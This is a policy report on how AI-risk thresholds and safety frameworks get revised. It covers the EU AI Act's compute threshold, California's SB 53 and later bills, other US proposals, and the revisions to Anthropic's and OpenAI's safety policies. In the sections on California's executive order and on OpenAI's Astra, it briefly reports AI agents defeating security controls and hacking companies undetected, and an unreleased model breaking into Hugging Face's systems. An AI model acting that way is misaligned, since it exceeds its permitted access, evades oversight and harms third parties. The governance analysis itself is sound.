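Designation and rebuttal can make up for a badly placed threshold while there are few doubtful cases, but each case needs staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If the central forecast for 2028 is right, there will be more than four models above the threshold for each of those 36 people, and looking for dangerous models below it would be additional work.

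### The code and the scheduled reviews

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is easier to revise than the law. It describes how providers can meet their duties and groups systemic risks under four headings: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code as appropriate, but sets no date for them.

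The Commission could originally give a code formal approval through an implementing act. Lawmakers removed that step in 2026 and now require the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This should make revisions quicker, but it also leaves the code with limited legal weight, because a provider that follows it is not presumed to have complied with the law. Only formal European standards create that presumption, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

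Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The compute threshold isn't part of that annual review, though it is probably the figure in the Act that goes out of date fastest. The Commission must also report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, it would increase 625-fold between reports.

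### Has the Commission changed it?

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article for the news service MLex. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

The Commission does not seem to have changed the threshold since. Its online text of the law, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and shows no amendment to Article 51. The Center for Data Innovation gave the same figure on 28 August, nearly four weeks after enforcement began. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold in mid-September, the three-month objection period would still have been running in early December, unless both institutions had cleared the change early.

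Lack of research does not explain the delay. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of experts working on how to classify models, and the European Commission (2025) published six of their reports in October 2025. In one of them, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend adjusting this threshold over time, with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The Commission therefore had organised evidence, which is half of planned adaptation, but had not committed to a date for using it.

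### Predictability on both sides

A stable threshold helps developers plan. A company that budgets 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model to stay below the threshold could still be covered if the Commission lowered it before release. Raising the threshold in the summer of 2026 would also have been awkward, because providers had spent a year preparing for enforcement in August, and some would have been released from their duties just before those duties became enforceable. On Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would keep Grok 3 but drop GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, without anyone having shown that the dropped models were safe.

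But fixing the threshold doesn't make its consequences predictable. As more ordinary models cross 10^25, more providers depend on how the Commission rules on their rebuttals. Developers of small, capable models can't be sure that the Commission won't designate their models. CERRE objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from the technological neutrality the Act started with, and the Center for Data Innovation wants definitions based on capabilities. Such definitions would follow the risk more closely but would be harder to apply before training, when the developer has no model to test.

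The second argument seems stronger, mainly because the Commission can already change the threshold at any time and in either direction, and a careful company has to allow for that. A published timetable, with a review each year and several months' notice of any new figure, would be more predictable than an open-ended power. A company would also find it harder to win a change by lobbying at a convenient moment.

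### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 to amend the Act. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. The table draws on the law's text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

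| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
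| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | Mainly under the AI Act | Mainly under machinery law, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028 |
| Presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, order a company to provide access to a system, and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

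Lawmakers left the duties on models with systemic risk in place, and enforcement began on time. This may matter most for global catastrophic risk. The long delays apply mostly to uses that can seriously harm individuals, for example by unfairly denying them a loan, although the high-risk list also covers safety systems in critical infrastructure.

### Correction or weakening?

There is a good practical case for the delay. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the standards did not exist. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have faced penalties under rules whose technical details nobody had settled.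 Banks were among those that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Lawmakers also limited the delay. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case that took too long. Parliament and the Council replaced this trigger with fixed dates. Companies now know when the rules will start, and the standards bodies can't postpone them by working slowly, although lawmakers could still pass another delay. The new ban, by contrast, tightens the Act in response to "nudification" apps that had become widespread after it was written.

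The argument that the Omnibus weakened the law starts with its timing. In July 2025, before the Commission proposed it, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission presented its proposal as simplification to help European business compete, and nobody produced evidence that AI used in hiring or credit decisions had become less harmful.

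The delay will also matter after the new dates pass, because a high-risk system sold before the rules apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems first sold during the extra sixteen months may therefore never have to meet the requirements, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

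Others think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing those demands does not fix them.

The Omnibus looks like a mixture of the two. The missing standards justified a delay, but lawmakers could have required systems sold during the delay to comply within a few years instead of exempting them all. The weaker duty on staff knowledge had nothing to do with the missing standards.

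### Legal speed and political will

The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to final text, even though two institutions had to agree on a law about 100 pages long. A delegated act changing one number would need some time to prepare and at most six months after adoption. The legal procedure therefore does not explain why the threshold stayed at 10^25.

A lack of political will is probably part of the explanation. On the high-risk rules, companies wanted a delay and could respectably argue for one because the standards were missing, and nobody could ignore the deadline of 2 August 2026. The threshold had no such deadline. Raising it would have looked like a concession to the largest developers, while lowering it would have brought in smaller companies just as the Commission was promising to reduce their burdens.

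The Commission may also have had better reasons to wait. Governments that want an update may disagree on whether to raise or lower the threshold, and the first months of enforcement should show how many providers contest the presumption and whether their arguments are sound. Waiting does little harm while the most capable models are far above the threshold and the Commission can designate exceptions. The harm grows with the number of doubtful cases, and the Act does little to make the Commission notice when this happens. The first report it must write on its delegated powers is due in late 2028, nine months before the powers' five-year term ends.

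## US frontier AI laws that rely on advice to legislatures

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold but has apparently not done so. In California, home to many of the largest AI developers, no official can change the threshold in the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. Instead, a state department reviews the law's definitions each year and advises the legislature, which can ignore the advice. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition of a frontier model, so changing it may now involve three legislatures.

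### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

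SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below most definitions of a global catastrophe. The law sets no safety standard of its own, so each company decides which tests to run and which results would be cause for concern.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers left those choices to companies partly because they did not know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act before they understand a risk may entrench rules that don't work, but people may suffer serious harm while lawmakers wait for better evidence. The International AI Safety Report had used the same term in January 2025, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could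 make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while the rules are still light. A company publicly commits to a way of assessing danger, and must summarise its findings when it releases a model. Incident reports and whistleblowers can then show where the assessments were wrong, and legislators can use this evidence to write more specific rules. Newsom's expert working group had recommended this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under the motto "trust but verify".

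Verification has been the weaker part. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, employee tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Lawmakers dropped an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, one to certify organisations that can verify AI safety and another to register AI auditors.

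The law also requires less reporting of near misses than it could. The July 2025 draft required companies to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The final text requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state may never learn of a theft that hurts no one. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. Companies must report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Since the law is meant to provide early evidence, it should have kept the broader definition, even if that meant more reports about minor events.

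### A yearly review

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must advise on whether three of the law's definitions need changing, and in what way: what counts as a frontier model, which companies are frontier developers, and which of those companies are large ones. It then reports to the legislature, which does not have to respond by any deadline or hold a vote.

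The department must consider five things:

1. Thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal definition exists, it must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.
2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it.
4. How simple the definition is to apply.
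5. Whether outsiders can verify that it applies.

The last three favour computation, which a developer can estimate in advance, over capability tests. The department may still recommend a definition based on capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, expected the department to consider one.

The section is also clearer than the EU AI Act about whether a threshold should rise or fall. The definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the threshold should generally rise as the largest models grow. But the committee also cited more efficient training, which is a reason to lower it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below 10^26 even though US government tests found them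 far easier to hijack than similar American models.

So far, the California Department of Technology has mainly collected opinions. It posted the three definitions on its website with a comment form, promised information sessions, and said it would review only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, lists a due date every January until 2039 but showed no report filed as of August 2026.

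Formally, this is planned adaptation, but the schedule works badly in the first year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, the day the department's advice is due, so the department may not have it when writing the advice. The deadline for comments also passed more than three months before Newsom ordered a separate review in response to new AI incidents.

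Even good advice would take time to become law. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make them urgent. A recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027 would therefore not normally change the definition until January 2028 at the earliest. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise supports the law, cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about 40 per cent during that year.

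### The power that lawmakers removed

California's lawmakers twice considered letting an official change the law's scope directly. The table compares those proposals with the final law.

| Bill | Who could change the scope | Method |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | A new Board of Frontier Models | Regulation |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General | Regulation, within limits set by the bill |
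| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature | A new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

Newsom called adaptability "critical" when he vetoed SB 1047, and his working group later urged lawmakers to provide ways to change both numerical thresholds and the metrics they use. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow the group's recommendations. The new draft allowed the Attorney General to redefine "large developer" by regulation, first by January 2027 and then every year.

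The committee's July 2025 analysis argued for this power because computation might become a poor guide to danger. The Attorney General could then switch to a measure based on capabilities or money. The draft required the Attorney General to consult widely, and did not allow him to extend the law to small developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without the legislature's permission. If such companies posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report this to the legislature and propose a remedy.

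The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the arrangement. They accepted that the law had to adapt, but argued that elected legislators should decide whom it covers and that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise. They also pointed out that the draft said only that the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations, so he could ignore the question for five years. They suggested that a legislative committee reviewing the definition every year might keep it more up to date.

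By September, lawmakers had removed the power. The committee's second analysis lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The industry won these concessions before the bill became law, so they were not an unwarranted weakening of a rule in force.

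The opponents had a reasonable point about separating powers, because the Attorney General would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued those that broke it. But their argument about expertise doesn't support the final version, because the Department of Technology usually oversees the state's own computer projects. Lawmakers could have given the power to a technical body and let the legislature veto its decisions within a few months, much as the EU does.

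One advantage of the final version is that the department must review the definitions every year, whereas the Attorney General could have chosen not to act. The legislature can also extend the law to small developers, which the Attorney General could not have done. The EU's experience suggests that an official with the power to change a threshold may leave it unchanged for years. California gave up a faster procedure, but the Attorney General might not have used it.

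### Incidents moved faster than the review

California began revising SB 53 before the department's first report was due. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. He also cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to advise him on four changes: independent evaluators inside AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover loss of control.

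The resulting report went further, recommending that the state itself set baseline safety standards and have the authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the 18 November announcement from Newsom's office. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

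California legislators introduced AB 1 and SB 27 on 7 December, the first day of the new session. AB 1 would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, matching the EU's, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of both bills. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would allow the same office to limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier AI research and to delay their use of new models to automate that research (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes both bills). Officials could adjust those limits without a new vote, so SB 27 would restore delegated power in a much stronger form than lawmakers removed in 2025.

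These proposals were prompted more by evidence than by a set schedule. Independent audits and shutdown capabilities had been in SB 1047, and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the governor was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In 2024 he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. By 2026 there were documented incidents but also much more public alarm, so it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from that of public pressure. It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from SB 53. The request to widen the reporting duty to "recently reported incidents" suggests that the law had not clearly required companies to report them.

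The statutory review could still matter because its recommendation may conflict with the bill. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition at the frontier, and the number of models above 10^26 is growing, so the department has grounds to recommend a higher threshold just as AB 1 would lower it. If the department explains its reasoning, legislators will at least have to choose openly between covering only the most advanced models and covering every model above a certain level of danger.

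Mowshowitz supports both bills but would not have supported one like SB 27 a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI may begin to improve itself within a year. That is a defensible reason to give officials more discretion, but his earlier worry still applies, since an office that normally handles earthquakes and wildfires would have to judge how much AI research is safe.

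### One definition in three states

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. As first passed, it applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computation and covered smaller models distilled from large ones. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take a similar approach, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

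A common definition saves companies work because a developer can calculate its training computation once and know whether it is covered in all three states, without keeping separate lists of models for each. But to adopt it, New York gave up its clause on distilled models, which addressed one of the main ways that capable models fall below a compute threshold.

Uniformity also makes the definition harder to change, because three legislatures now have to make the same change to keep it uniform. If each had an even chance of adopting a recommended change in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of all three adopting it that year would be one in eight. In practice they watch each other, and New York adopted California's language within about six months of SB 53 becoming law. But companies will tell any legislature that considers moving first that it is creating a patchwork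 of definitions.

This obstacle is greater for loosening the rule than for tightening it, because one legislature can tighten it for a company that sells nationwide, but all three must act to loosen it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which no state covers today, and sells it nationwide. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25, the developer would have to publish a report on the model, and people in New York and Illinois could read it too. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still be covered in the other two states.

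New York would still gain less from California's change than from its own, because its officials would not receive the incident reports that go to California. The federal government could also end this arrangement. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, uses California's definition and would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years after enactment. During that time, no state could change its own threshold in response to new developments.

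The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. A single federal definition would remove the need for legislatures to coordinate, but it would leave no state law to fall back on if the federal body neglected its task or companies persuaded it to set the threshold too high.

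### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep tightening their rules if federal officials were slow to act.

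Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator stop a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have none to tighten as the technology changed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would decide on each model, and could presumably become stricter as they learned more, without waiting for Congress to change a number in the law. This would be less predictable for developers, who might finish an expensive training run before learning whether they can sell the result.

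The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals most directly with the pace of AI development. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Requiring approval before release does not by itself stop a company from building more capable models and using them internally. A limit on capability growth would cover that work, but officials would need an agreed way to measure capability, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the measurements.

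Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, it would increase about 11 times over that period. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the two California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. A new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write rules, as the small size of the EU's enforcement team shows. Congress could shorten the most dangerous part of the delay by having the power to block a model take effect immediately and phasing in the rest.

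## AI developers' safety policies, which their authors can rewrite

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but each company writes its own. Some companies had been doing so voluntarily for years. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for the state laws and the EU AI Act. A company can change its policy without a legislative vote or government consent, which makes it easy to correct mistakes but also to drop promises that have become burdensome.

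### Following one threshold

In each policy, the company describes a capability level at which a model would become dangerous, tests its models for that capability, and requires certain safeguards once a model reaches that level.

OpenAI calls its capability levels High and Critical. Under the version of its safety policy that it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends how strong the safeguards should be.

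In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them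 without a person guiding each step.

The test results affected the company's work within days, as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a further cause, an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The safeguards were the weaker part of the scheme. A critical 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not state how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching levels that had been hypothetical. The company was therefore revising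 its rules for Critical models while the first such model awaited release.

### Three years of revisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a list of required safeguards. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before that level's safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

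Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose each change. The board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects some of the directors. The table draws on the change record in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last column gives this report's assessment of each change, which the company might dispute.

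| Version | Main changes | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments, up from three; added a threshold for AI research | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent ones crowd out better ones | Mostly loosened, with one new threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | Mixed |
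| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | These insiders add little to the risk at that level | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause regardless of rivals; added regular risk reports and public goals | One company cannot make the industry safe | Loosened the main promise, tightened reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold | Readers found it ambiguous | Mostly clarified |
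| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None recorded | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat of concern | Unclear from the record |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; let fewer staff see unredacted reports; required disclosure of redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and the company had grown | Mixed |

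Before writing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small failures. It had finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these failures created minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. That explanation is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but doubling the interval between tests after missing a deadline also made the rule easier to keep.

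Anthropic also corrected a forecast in version 2.0. The first policy had required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had originally set, did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing.

Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to jailbreak a publicly available model than to steal one, and that few employees could steal one. The timing still looked bad, because Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

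The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy lists recommendations for the whole industry at each capability level, alongside what Anthropic plans to do. The company writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

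Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. First, if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are at a similar stage and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to skimp on precautions is probably strongest.

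Both promises depend on what counts as highly capable, which Anthropic decides using its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. In the company's example, if a normal year's improvement is equivalent to using nine times more computation, a doubled rate would be equivalent to using 81 times more.

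Version 3.4 settled a difficult case by specifying that the threshold is not crossed when AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without the tools but stays at ninefold with them, the tools have doubled the rate, giving two threefold gains a year instead of one (3 × 3 = 9), but progress overall is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is a fair point about the danger of runaway progress, but it also means that the conditional promises and one of the duties to get outside review may start to apply later.

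### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a living document. OpenAI made one major revision, in April 2025, before starting the current rewrite. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes, and the company's leadership decides on them.

The 2025 revision tightened OpenAI's policy by adding reports on the strength of its safeguards to the existing reports on capabilities. But it also dropped the requirement to test whether a model could persuade people on a dangerous scale, a risk OpenAI planned to handle through its usage rules. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this change because it made testing for disinformation voluntary.

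Critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risks, also objected to a new clause about competitors. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

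These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the duty to make the adjustment public. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also easier to satisfy than it looks, because once one dangerous system is on the market, each further company can argue that its own adds little. If five developers each added an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, each could call its share small, but the combined risk would be almost 5 per cent.

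A policy also needs people to carry it out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for carrying out its policy in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Correction or broken promise?

Defenders of the revisions argue that companies wrote their first policies with poor information, since nobody knew in 2023 which tests would still be informative two years later or which abilities would turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and now asks for a convincing argument that the risk is low. A developer that kept to an obsolete list could spend its effort on the wrong precautions. Defenders also say it is honest to remove a promise that would no longer make the world safer, because leaving it in would mislead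 people.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. This is the problem of time inconsistency again, because the company has a strong reason to revise its promise once a pause would hurt the company.

The defenders are right about most of the tests and definitions, because Anthropic had used them and could explain what went wrong. Version 3.0 is harder to defend this way. Anthropic changed its mind about whether pausing alone would help, without finding that the risk was smaller, and its main argument was already available in 2023, when it also had competitors. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an important AI research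 threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic therefore changed the policy when it was close to requiring more of the company. This comes near to unwarranted weakening, although Anthropic was unusually open about its reasons.

A developer can weaken its promises and still act cautiously. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company was delaying the first stage of training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular security incident. But outsiders can't count on the next chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, to make the same choice.

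### What outsiders can check

Public change records make it harder to weaken a policy quietly. Anthropic keeps old versions online and has published marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions. But it lists none for versions 2.0 or 3.0, and its change-record entry for version 3.0 mostly refers readers to a separate explanation. As a result, the largest revisions are the hardest for readers to check.

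Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so employees and critics may see a change only once it is in force. A simple improvement would be to let the company tighten a rule at once but require it to wait 90 days before loosening one. The delay would be a problem if a rule turned out to be harmful, but the company could make an exception for emergencies and explain it publicly.

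Board approval adds a check on managers, though directors also have an interest in the company's commercial success. Anthropic need only consult the Trust, which is more independent, about changes to the policy. But both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Outside reviewers examine those reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. A full review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Nobody outside the company has to review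 changes to the policy itself.

California's SB 53 provides a stronger check. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. However, a company can meet these requirements with a separate document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for its duties in California and under the EU's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The legal duty to explain changes may therefore not cover the more ambitious promises, which a company is most likely to want to drop.

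### What one company cannot do alone

A company's safety policy covers only that company, however well the company revises it. Mengesha (March 2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies are strong at controlling what a single developer releases but weak at helping the whole field adapt. They set internal triggers and name decision-makers, but rarely explain what several companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed.

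Many possible failures don't fit one company's categories. A cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself outside the company's control but be unable to improve itself. Under present arrangements, the people who have to respond might first discuss such a problem during the crisis. The breach of Hugging Face, a few months after the paper, was a small example of one developer's failure harming another organisation.

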